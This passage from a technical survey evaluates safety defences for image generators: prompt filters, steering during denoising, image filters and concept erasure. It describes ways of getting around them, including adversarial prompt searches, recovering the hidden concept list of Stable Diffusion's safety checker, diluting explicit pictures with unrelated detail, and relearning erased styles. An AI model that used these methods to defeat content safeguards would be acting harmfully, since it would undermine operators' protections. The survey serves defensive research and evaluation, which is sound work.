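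| Harmless captions refused or flagged, COCO | 35.1% | 47.7% | 0.15% |

Three commercial text-moderation services refused at most 4% of the harmless captions but missed most of the indirectly worded prompts.

SafeGuider's advantage is large, but part of it may come from the choice of data. Its training examples included prompts from the *ART* collection and captions from Conceptual Captions. The *ART* collection contains only prompts that three text detectors had already accepted, which puts other text filters at a disadvantage. The harmless examples are plain descriptions of photographs, while many of the attack prompts come from a website where people share prompts for image generators. A classifier could separate these partly by style, and might then flag a harmless prompt full of artistic terms. The prompts in the table were written for other targets, so they do not show how well an attacker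 could do by searching for prompts that get past SafeGuider itself.

Qi and colleagues' figures for GuardT2I are harder to reconcile with its developers' results. In both studies it missed about a quarter of the indirectly worded sexual prompts. But its developers had set it to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, while Qi and colleagues measured refusal rates of 48% and 73%. A different threshold alone would normally have changed the share of sexual prompts it missed as well, so the choice of harmless prompts probably matters a great deal. GuardT2I refuses any prompt that its language model reconstructs badly, which could include harmless captions unlike those it was trained on.

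### What a small false-alarm rate costs

Many of these studies summarise a filter by its AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. GuardT2I's average AUC was 96.8%, but at the threshold where it detected 95% of harmful prompts, it also flagged 19.3% of harmless ones. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested detectors that look for instructions hidden in the text a language model processes, and found that two with high AUCs still raised many false alarms or missed many attacks.

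Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that a service receives a million requests and 1,000 of them break its rules. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 950 bad requests and 9,990 good ones. If r is the share of requests that break the rules, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

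r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

In the example this gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), so about 8.7% of refusals would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad prompts, 99% of the same filter's refusals would be correct. For half of the refusals in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. At GuardT2I's average false-alarm rate of 19.3%, the service would wrongly refuse more than 190,000 good requests. At SafeGuider's rate of 0.15% on COCO captions, it would wrongly refuse about 1,500, if real requests resembled those captions.

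Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Zhang and colleagues call frequent ones unacceptable in commercial products. Yang, Gao and colleagues consider GuardT2I's less serious, because the ones they examined involved rare terms that the generator could hardly draw. They suggest a stricter threshold for operators who want more security. The outside test weakens their argument, since COCO captions describe everyday scenes. Qi and colleagues add that some people get unsafe pictures through careless wording rather than malice, so their system changes the prompt instead of refusing it. Users may then receive something they did not ask for, but a false alarm inconveniences them less than it would if the system refused the prompt.

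Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. If a harmlessly worded prompt produces a bloody picture, refusing it is a false alarm if the filter is judged by the prompt, but correct if it is judged by the picture. *SafeGuider* counts such prompts as attacks, while *ART* treats the people who write them as the ones who need protection. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how severe the content is. Turning away ten legitimate users to stop one mildly offensive picture isn't worthwhile, but an operator might accept the same ratio for content that causes serious harm.

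## Steering the picture while it is being generated

Steering acts during denoising, whereas a prompt filter has to predict from the text what a picture will contain. Steering changes the denoiser's predictions, or the vectors that guide them, without altering the model's weights. The user still receives a picture, ideally the requested one without the forbidden content.

### Negative prompts

The simplest method is a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. As Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, explain, the sampler uses the noise prediction for this description in place of the prediction without a prompt. The rule for classifier-free guidance becomes

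ê = e_n + s · (e_c − e_n)

where e_n is the prediction for the negative prompt. In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave 2.45. If the negative prompt gives 0.6, the result is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the sampler moves the other way. But the result changes wherever e_n differs from the prediction without a prompt, even if the request has nothing to do with the unwanted content.

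### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wanted to change only the parts of a picture that were becoming unsafe. Their method keeps the prediction without a prompt, e_u, and adds a third prediction, e_s, for a fixed description of unsafe content. The description lists 20 terms, including hate, violence, nudity and weapons. The direction from e_u to e_s leads towards such content, so the sampler subtracts it:

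ê = e_u + s · (e_c − e_u − g), with g = m · (e_s − e_u)

The factor m is set separately for each number in the latent:

m = min(1, k · |e_c − e_s|) if e_c − e_s < λ, and m = 0 otherwise

Here λ is the threshold and k the safety scale. (The paper prints max instead of min, but its text describes a factor that never exceeds 1.)

With λ = 0.01, k = 1,000 and e_s = 0.6, the difference e_c − e_s is −0.1, which is below the threshold. Then m = 1, g = 0.4, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55. If e_s is 0.3, the difference is 0.2 and the result stays at 2.45. The test is imprecise, so the sampler can also change harmless pictures. For example, if the prompt has no effect on this number, e_c is 0.2, which is still below 0.6, and the sampler changes the result from 0.2 to −2.8.

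Two further controls are a warm-up period, which limits the changes, and momentum, which speeds them up. During the warm-up, the sampler applies no safety guidance, which preserves the picture's overall composition. Momentum adds a running average of earlier corrections, so the sampler corrects more strongly where the corrections have gone in the same direction for several steps. The sampler builds up this average during the warm-up, before it applies any corrections, which helps it remove unsafe content that has formed by then.

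Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings. Weak usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. For prompts that would produce nudity, Medium may add a bikini, while Strong and Max add more clothing, such as a dress. At Max, the threshold is so high that m is 1 almost everywhere. Apart from momentum, the formula then reduces to e_u + s · (e_c − e_s), which differs from a negative prompt only in its first term. Max also often behaved like a negative prompt in experiments.

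### The I2P prompts

To test the method, the same group built I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. They searched Lexica, a public collection of prompts and pictures, for 26 terms covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They kept up to 250 prompts per term and removed duplicates.

Lexica's search used CLIP embeddings to compare each term with the pictures, so a prompt could enter the set because its picture looked violent or sexual, even if its wording did not. A toxicity detector rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

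Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They classified the pictures with NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a wide range of inappropriate content. The table also gives the FID on ordinary captions, where lower is better.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold λ | I2P pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
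| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | – |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

A negative prompt did about as well as Medium. The classifiers' false-positive rate was roughly 9%, so few of the pictures flagged at Max may really have been inappropriate.

Even with steering, some prompts produce many flagged pictures, which the averages don't show. In a random batch of 25 prompts, the worst one was expected to have 96% of its pictures flagged without steering and 60% at Max, though false positives inflate both figures. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) found similar outliers in several other models, both with negative prompts and with SEGA, another guidance method, which did better overall.

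Steering also reduced the differences between countries in how often the model produced nudity, but did not remove them. With neutral prompts about people's bodies in 50 countries, Stable Diffusion produced nudity in 35% of pictures on average, but in over 75% for Japan. The Strong setting lowered the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to about 12%. Countries with higher rates without steering still tended to have higher rates with it (correlation 0.52).

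Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the denoiser has learned which pictures match the description of unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such pictures from the training data.

### Changing the prompt's vectors

Two methods from 2024 change the prompt's vectors before they reach the denoiser. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, remove unsafe directions from them. They encode a list of unsafe terms and place the resulting vectors in the columns of a matrix C. The matrix

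P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects any vector v onto the space these terms span, and v − Pv is the part outside that space. In two dimensions, with the unsafe direction along the first axis, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

To find the tokens that make a prompt unsafe, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe space. It flags a token if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens. It then removes the unsafe part of the flagged token's vector and projects the result onto a space built from the prompt's own vectors, to preserve as much of the request as possible.

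The sampler uses the altered vectors for a limited number of steps:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

where p is the original embedding and p_proj the projected one. Yoon and colleagues present this as adjusting the strength to the prompt, but the formula allows only a narrow range, from five steps when the two embeddings point the same way to about nine when they are opposite.

Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, use a trained module instead. A small network checks every short run of tokens in the prompt for unsafe phrases. If it finds one, SteerDiff replaces the phrase's vector e with

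e′ = ε · We + (1 − ε) · e

SteerDiff trains the matrix W on pairs of phrases such as "killed" and "saved", with the loss ‖e_safe − We_unsafe‖². The strength ε is fixed, so SteerDiff may overcorrect borderline prompts. It also uses one matrix for all subjects, so it cannot suppress violence without also suppressing nudity.

On I2P, the classifiers flagged 4.5% of pictures with SteerDiff, 5.2% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting, and 30.2% with no defence. A word list made from SteerDiff's training phrases reduced the rate only to 17.9%, as expected given how few explicit words the prompts contain. The paper reports SteerDiff's rate on the sexual prompts in I2P inconsistently, as 16.3% in one table and 6.9% in another.

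SteerDiff's network also flagged 99.8% of the I2P prompts and almost none of the COCO captions. Most I2P prompts produced harmless pictures even without a defence, so the network may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart by style.

### Results against adversarial prompts

I2P prompts come from ordinary users. Both papers also tested nudity prompts from three attack programs, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. The first two search for prompts that bring back suppressed content. The table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including those for ESD, a concept-erasure method.

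| Defence | P4D, *SteerDiff* study | P4D, *SAFREE* study | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.21% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% |
| ESD | 55.40% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 48.21% | 86.1% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 37.25% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| SAFREE | – | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% |
| SteerDiff | 25.36% | – | 27.9% | 28.8% |

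SteerDiff's rate of 25.36% under P4D is the lowest in its own study, but it is not comparable with SAFREE's 38.4% because the two studies' figures for Safe Latent Diffusion at Max differ by a factor of two. On the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts, their figures for the older defences differ by no more than half a point, so the two methods can be compared. SAFREE did better against Ring-A-Bell, and SteerDiff did better against MMA-Diffusion.

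The formula for Safe Latent Diffusion suggests one reason it did badly here. Suppose an optimised prompt pushes the prediction in the earlier example to 1.0, beyond the 0.6 of the unsafe description. The difference is then 0.4, which is above the threshold at every setting except Max, so the sampler makes no correction at those settings. At Max it subtracts 0.4, but the result is still 3.2, well above the 2.45 from the original prompt.

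SAFREE also works on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses the transformer design of Esser and colleagues, it reduced P4D's success rate from 71.5% to 27.1%. But the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion attacks are older than SAFREE and SteerDiff, so a search aimed at either defence might succeed more often.

### Checking the half-finished picture

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, look for forbidden content in the picture instead of the prompt. Twice during generation, their program computes the estimate of the finished picture that the denoiser's prediction makes possible. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checks the estimate for forbidden content. If it finds any, the program changes the output of the cross-attention layers for the remaining steps:

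A′ = (1 − M) · A(prompt) + M · A(replacement)

The replacement describes a harmless substitute, such as clothing in place of nudity. After the first check, M is 1 where the picture resembles the forbidden content and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. After the second check, M is 1 everywhere, because few steps remain and some content, such as a painting style, covers the whole picture.

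A later check is more accurate but leaves fewer steps in which to correct the picture. On prompts chosen for producing the highest detector scores, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated nudity in 61.5% of pictures. With 50 denoising steps, one check after 10 steps reduced this to about 13%. One check after 30 steps was nearly always correct, but it reduced the rate only to 40% because too few steps were left. Checking at both points reduced the rate to 4%.

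A negative prompt worked poorly as a late correction. It reduced nudity to 18.5% when applied from the start, but only to 48.5% when applied after a check detected a problem.

Meng and colleagues compared their method with two others, setting each to suppress nudity, shocking content, birds, couches and two painting styles at once. The table gives the share of pictures with the unwanted content, the CLIP score on harmless captions (higher is better), and the total time per picture.

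| Method | Nudity, user prompts | Shocking content, user prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.5% | 95.0% | – | 31.73 | 2.81 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 3.5% | 42.0% | 9% | 28.91 | 3.95 |
| SAFREE | 14.0% | 43.5% | 47% | 30.89 | 14.30 |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0% | 37.0% | 5% | 30.81 | 8.48 |

SAFREE did much worse than Safe Latent Diffusion against Ring-A-Bell, the reverse of the result in the *SAFREE* study. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and Yoon and colleagues suppressed only nudity, so the methods' ranking seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

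The paper's claim that Concept Corrector is 75.4% faster than SAFREE is based only on generation time (3.52 seconds against 14.30). With the checks included, the saving is 41%. Small specialised detectors reduce the total time to 4.26 seconds, but the experimenters used the same detectors to score the results, which probably makes that version look better than it is. Measurements of SAFREE's speed also differ. It took 3.6 times as long as Safe Latent Diffusion in this test, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured almost identical times (9.85 and 9.82 seconds).

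### What steering misses and what it damages

Most of these methods need someone to describe in advance what the picture should not contain. That is easier for nudity than for "shocking" content, which can take many forms. Meng and colleagues added terms such as blood and unusual faces to the description for all three methods, but a detector still flagged at least 37% of the pictures. Concept Corrector does not depend on the prompt's wording, but its vision-language model still needs a list of things to look for.

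Kim and colleagues argue that words specify some concepts poorly, for example when people disagree about whether a nude in a painting is acceptable. They have people rate generated pictures and train a new embedding to represent what the raters objected to. This embedding can replace the words in a negative prompt or in Safe Latent Diffusion. It can follow human judgement more closely than words can, but it is still fixed before the user writes a prompt.

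A stronger setting suppresses more unsafe content but also degrades harmless pictures more. At its Max setting, Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest CLIP score of the ten defences that Meng and colleagues tested. When Yoon and colleagues compared steered pictures from harmless captions with unsteered ones, the FID rose from 31 at Medium to 51 at Max.

Schramowski and colleagues argue that steering does not reduce quality, because people rated the pictures steered at the Max setting as equal or better in 64% of comparisons. But that figure includes ties, and people preferred the unsteered picture in the other 36%.

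Meng and colleagues acknowledge that anyone running a model with open weights can leave steering out, so they recommend their method mainly for commercial services. Such services can also check the finished picture. Schramowski and colleagues recommend this check for sensitive uses, such as products for children, even when steering is at its Max setting.

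## Filters that check the finished picture

An image filter checks the picture itself, so it can block a forbidden picture even when the prompt was gibberish or contained nothing harmful. But its developers still have to define what it should recognise. Older filters rely on a fixed set of concepts or on labelled examples, while some recent ones take a written policy as input each time they check a picture.

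### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an image filter called the safety checker. Its developers published the code without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the rules from the code. CLIP's image encoder first turns the finished picture into an embedding v of 768 numbers. The checker compares v with 17 fixed vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which is CLIP's embedding of a word or phrase for unwanted content. It replaces the picture with a black image if

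cos(v, c_i) > T_i − δ for any i

Each concept has its own threshold T_i, between 0.18 and 0.22. These values are low, as CLIP's similarities between pictures and texts generally are. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the similarities were below 0.3 even for unaltered prompts.

The correction δ is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 if the picture matches one of three further concepts, all describing children, so the check is stricter for such pictures. (This follows the paper's text; its pseudocode reverses the condition.) For example, if a concept's threshold is 0.19, a picture with a similarity of 0.185 normally passes, but the checker blocks it if it also matches one of those three concepts.

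### The hidden list

The developers published the 17 concepts only as vectors. Rando and colleagues recovered them much as an intruder recovers a weak password from its stored hash. They ran CLIP's text encoder on long lists of words and looked for any whose encoding had a similarity of 1 with one of the vectors. Encoding the words took about a minute on one graphics processor. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They later learned that LAION, the group behind the training data, had listed the concepts in plain text in an obscure online repository, which confirmed the result.

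All 17 concepts concerned sexual content. None covered violence, and violent and gory pictures passed the checker in every trial.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of one politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked eight. It blocked none when they replaced his name with another politician's or an actress's, or with "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of this politician close to one of the forbidden concepts. One prompt is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the example shows that false alarms can fall mainly on particular people, which would not be visible in an average rate.

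The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit language. The researchers thought this reason was valid but that the disadvantages outweighed it. Companies that built products on the model could not tell that violence went unchecked, so they had no reason to add a filter for it. A hidden list could also conceal censorship. The secrecy gave little protection, since a simple search was enough to recover the list.

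They recommended that developers document what a filter covers, keep a public record of its known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones. They also favoured releasing models in stages, so that researchers can test the safeguards first. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, had given researchers early access, but the checker became available only three days before the public release.

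Documentation remained thin after the paper appeared. The commit history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022) shows that a model card followed in November 2022, three months after the weights. The "Model Description" entry in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is "More information needed".

### One score for a whole picture

Explicit pictures passed the checker more easily when they also contained many unrelated details. With one detailed prompt, about half of the explicit pictures got through. This happens because CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, so harmless content moves that vector away from the forbidden concept.

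A toy model shows the effect. Let f be a vector of length 1 for forbidden content and h a vector of length 1 for harmless content, perpendicular to f. If a picture's embedding is a·f + b·h, its similarity to the forbidden concept is

cos = a / √(a² + b²)

This is 1/√2, or 0.71, for equal parts of forbidden and harmless content, and 1/√10, or 0.32, for one part forbidden to three parts harmless. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the first picture and pass the second, although a is 1 in both. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the second picture, but a picture with one part to four, at 0.24, would still pass. In practice, a lower threshold would also block more harmless pictures, because harmless subjects are not all perpendicular to forbidden ones.

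Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into its components and checking each one separately. If the picture with one part to three consisted of four equal regions, with all the forbidden content in one, that region would have a similarity of 1, well above any threshold. But the filter would have to run four times, and if each region had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 3.9% of harmless pictures would trigger at least one. Rando and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding. They did not test either idea.

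### Wider coverage and new weaknesses

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared five older classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, with three vision-language models. They collected about 10,000 pictures, real ones from LAION-5B and AI-made ones from Lexica, and labelled them according to 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags):

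F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 was close to 80 out of 100 for sexual and shocking pictures, but below 60 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Most of the older classifiers covered only a few categories. Those trained only on real-world pictures did worse on AI-made ones, which included artistic versions of unsafe scenes and grids of several pictures.

The labels are uncertain. Two people judged each picture and a third settled disagreements, but agreement was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Some of the filters' apparent errors may therefore be pictures that people would also disagree about.

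Qu and colleagues also tested small pixel changes designed to fool the filters. The vision-language models resisted these changes better than the older classifiers did, but an attacker with the models' weights could still fool them. NudeNet, the nudity detector that Schramowski and colleagues used to score Safe Latent Diffusion, was among the easiest to fool.

Many operators use a prompt filter and an image filter together. In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues tested this combination on edited pictures and found that it failed about as often as the image filter alone. Failures were far less common with image filters the attack had not targeted.

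If two filters each miss 20% of forbidden pictures and their errors are independent, only 4% should get past both. This estimate does not hold when an attacker can defeat each filter separately. Filters fail less often against attacks that weren't designed to beat them, which suggests that a company benefits from keeping its filter's weights private. That is a reason against the full openness Rando and colleagues recommend, but the company could still document which subjects the filter covers.

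### Filters that read a policy

A vision-language model takes text as well as a picture, so an operator can supply the rules in writing. Qu and colleagues put the definition of a category, such as hateful symbols and negative stereotypes, in the instruction that accompanied the picture. In one version they also told the model to disregard its own definition of unsafe. The models often answered in long sentences, so a second network classified each answer as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

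*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with a structured policy, which a language model writes from the operator's rules. To add a category, the operator writes a definition and a few examples in words, without collecting pictures or retraining the filter. On eight subjects missing from its training categories, including gambling and alcohol, the filter did about as well as general-purpose vision-language models and much better than two other specialised filters. It did best with four written examples, and adding many more made it less accurate. A smaller version tended to use its original categories even when the policy defined new ones.

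Speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer the older classifiers. SafeVision takes 0.065 seconds to label a picture and 0.313 seconds to add an explanation, while the older classifiers in the same study took between 0.03 and 0.56 seconds per picture. On six collections, each devoted to one kind of unsafe picture, SafeVision correctly classified 74% to 97% of pictures, whereas NudeNet scored zero on five of the six. The zero scores suggest that those five collections contained no harmless pictures, so the comparison is probably of little use for judging false alarms.

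### How SafeGuard-VL learns

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that filters of this kind still tend to memorise the policy used in training. They trained their own filter, SafeGuard-VL, in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters.

The first stage fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL to describe unsafe content without judging it. Qwen2.5-VL first captions about 100,000 pictures, but usually leaves out explicit details. A more permissive model then adds the missing details, changing as little else as possible, and the corrected captions become the fine-tuning data.

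The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a picture and a written policy, produces several answers, and earns a reward for each one whose verdict matches the correct label. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The same picture can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

On UnsafeBench, the original model scored an F1 of 41.7. The first stage of training raised it to 67.0 and the second to 72.2. Fine-tuning on captions without the added details reached only 53.2, so the corrected captions account for much of the gain. On sexual pictures, the finished filter scored 89.0. Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker scored 78.5, the best result among the older classifiers, so it was reasonably good at the one subject it covered. The two-stage training also lowered the model's average on general tests of picture understanding from 56.9 to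 53.1.

### When the policy changes

UnsafeBench uses one set of rules throughout, so a high score does not show that a filter follows the policy it receives. Piao and colleagues therefore built SafeEditBench from 62 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a copy in which an image editor has changed only the offending detail, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the pictures under five policies, ranging from one that allows every picture to one that forbids even a kiss. The overall score averages F1 across the policies, but uses accuracy instead for the most permissive one.

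The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.7. A version of SafeGuard-VL trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6, so the training made it slightly worse at this task. Adding edited pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4, less than one point above the original model.

Even some of the higher scores are weak. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the pictures were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would have had an F1 of about 74 (precision 0.59, recall 1). The original model scored 70.3, and the version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 64.7.

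Another experiment trained the model on a single policy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy produced a filter that approved every picture under every policy. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4, but lowered accuracy under the most permissive one from 47.5% to 40.7%. Piao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning did less damage to performance under other policies. It also produced a smaller gain, as training on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy only to 72.9.

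Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested the problem more directly, with 265 pictures and an average of 7.55 versions of the policy for each. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids. Their policy-shift score uses pairs of cases that have the same picture but different correct decisions, and a pair counts only if the filter gets both right. A filter that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both cases, so it scores zero even though half of its answers are right.

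The table gives results out of 100 for four filters built on Qwen models. QwenGuard is an older filter, trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the data that SafeGuard-VL uses for reinforcement learning. PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own filter.

| Filter | UnsafeBench, F1 | SafeEditBench | PolicyShiftBench, F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, without safety training | 41.7 | 48.7 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
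| QwenGuard | 43.6 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 62.4 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard | 64.1 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Reinforcement learning made SafeGuard-VL better at recognising risky pictures, raising its score on UnsafeBench by about 21 points. But it did not learn to change its decisions when the rules changed, and its policy-shift score stayed close to zero. The best of three commercial general-purpose models had a policy-shift score of 50.6.

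PolicyShiftGuard owes much of its advantage to training on matched pairs. Let s₊ be the filter's score for "unsafe" when the policy forbids the picture, and s₋ its score for the same picture when the policy allows it. One term of the training loss is

max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

where m is the required margin. If m is 0.5 and the two scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero only when the scores differ by at least 0.5, so recognising the picture is not enough. Without this term, F1 on PolicyShiftBench fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though the filter trained on the same additional examples. Having the model write out its reasoning before deciding also lowered F1, to 64.6.

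Song and colleagues designed both the filter and the benchmark, but PolicyShiftGuard also did best on SafeEditBench, which another group built. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policy used in training to 69.9% on policies held back for testing, while people scored 88% and 90%. Software derived the correct answers by applying each policy's rules to picture features that three vision-language models had identified, so some of the people's errors may be mistakes in the labels.

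## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, so users of an open-weight model cannot simply leave it out as they can a filter. It aims to stop the model from producing the chosen concept without making its other outputs worse.

According to Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the first aim is that a prompt including the erased concept must not produce a picture typical of that concept. This condition is too weak for a concept such as nudity, which also appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it. Many of the I2P prompts, for example, do not mention nudity.

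### Training a model against its own predictions

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the denoiser to move away from a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, started from the probability P(x) that the original model produces a picture x. They wanted to lower it more for pictures that show the concept c more clearly:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^h

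The exponent h sets the strength of the erasure. If the original model produces two pictures equally often, and P(c | x) is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, then with h = 1 the new model should produce the second nine times as often as the first.

Computing these probabilities directly is impractical, but the denoiser provides the gradients of their logarithms. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x), so

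∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − h · [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

At each noise level, the gradient of log P(x) is proportional to the noise prediction without a prompt, and the gradient of log P(x | c) to the prediction with prompt c. The factor is the same for both, so it cancels, which leaves a target for the new model's prediction:

target = e(x, t) − h · [e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)]

Here x is the noisy latent at step t. In the running example, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With h = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

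Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen and supplies both predictions in the target. The other receives the prompt c and is trained to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. It also generates the partly denoised latents used for training, so the developer needs only a short description, such as an artist's name, and no pictures. Gandikota and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 updates, with one latent per update.

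Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the removal, just as it amplified the concept in the original model. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 before the removal.

ESD's training target steers the model away from the erased concept but doesn't specify what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the concept with something unrelated and can disrupt the layout and meaning of other images. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD does not account for how the erased concept relates to others. Its loss includes nothing to remove synonyms of the concept or preserve similar concepts.

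Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not get around the removal even with access to the weights, but *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) later showed that training a new word embedding brought erased styles back.

### Which layers to train

The choice of which layers to train determines how widely the removal applies. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which respond to particular words in the prompt. ESD-u trains only the other layers, which help to draw a car, for instance, whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

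When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from pictures whose prompts named him and had little effect on other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed some features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for erasing the styles of named artists and ESD-u for erasing nudity and objects.

Later papers describe ESD-u inconsistently. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), for example, describes it as training all the parameters, so results labelled ESD-u may not all come from the same procedure. That paper also found that ESD-x did less damage to other concepts.

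### Solving for the new weights

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new weights directly, in less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply it to the matrices that produce the cross-attention layers' keys and values from the text vectors. Let W₀ be one of these matrices before the edit and W the same matrix afterwards. For each concept c_i in the set E to be erased, the developer chooses a replacement, and v_i is the output of W₀ for that replacement. The developer also lists a set P of concepts c_j whose outputs should stay the same. UCE then minimises

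Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = (Σ_E v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The replacement for an artist's name can be "art". For nudity, it is the empty prompt, which leaves less for guidance to amplify.

A small case shows how the formula works. Let W₀ = (1, 1), a matrix with a single row. The edit should send the vector (1, 0) to 0 and preserve the outputs for (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 1 and 1.4. The first bracket is

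0 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) + 1.4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 2.12)

The second bracket is a matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). Its inverse has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives W = (0.18, 1.24).

| Vector | Purpose | Output before | Output wanted | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Erase | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0, 1) | Preserve | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
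| (0.6, 0.8) | Preserve | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.10 |

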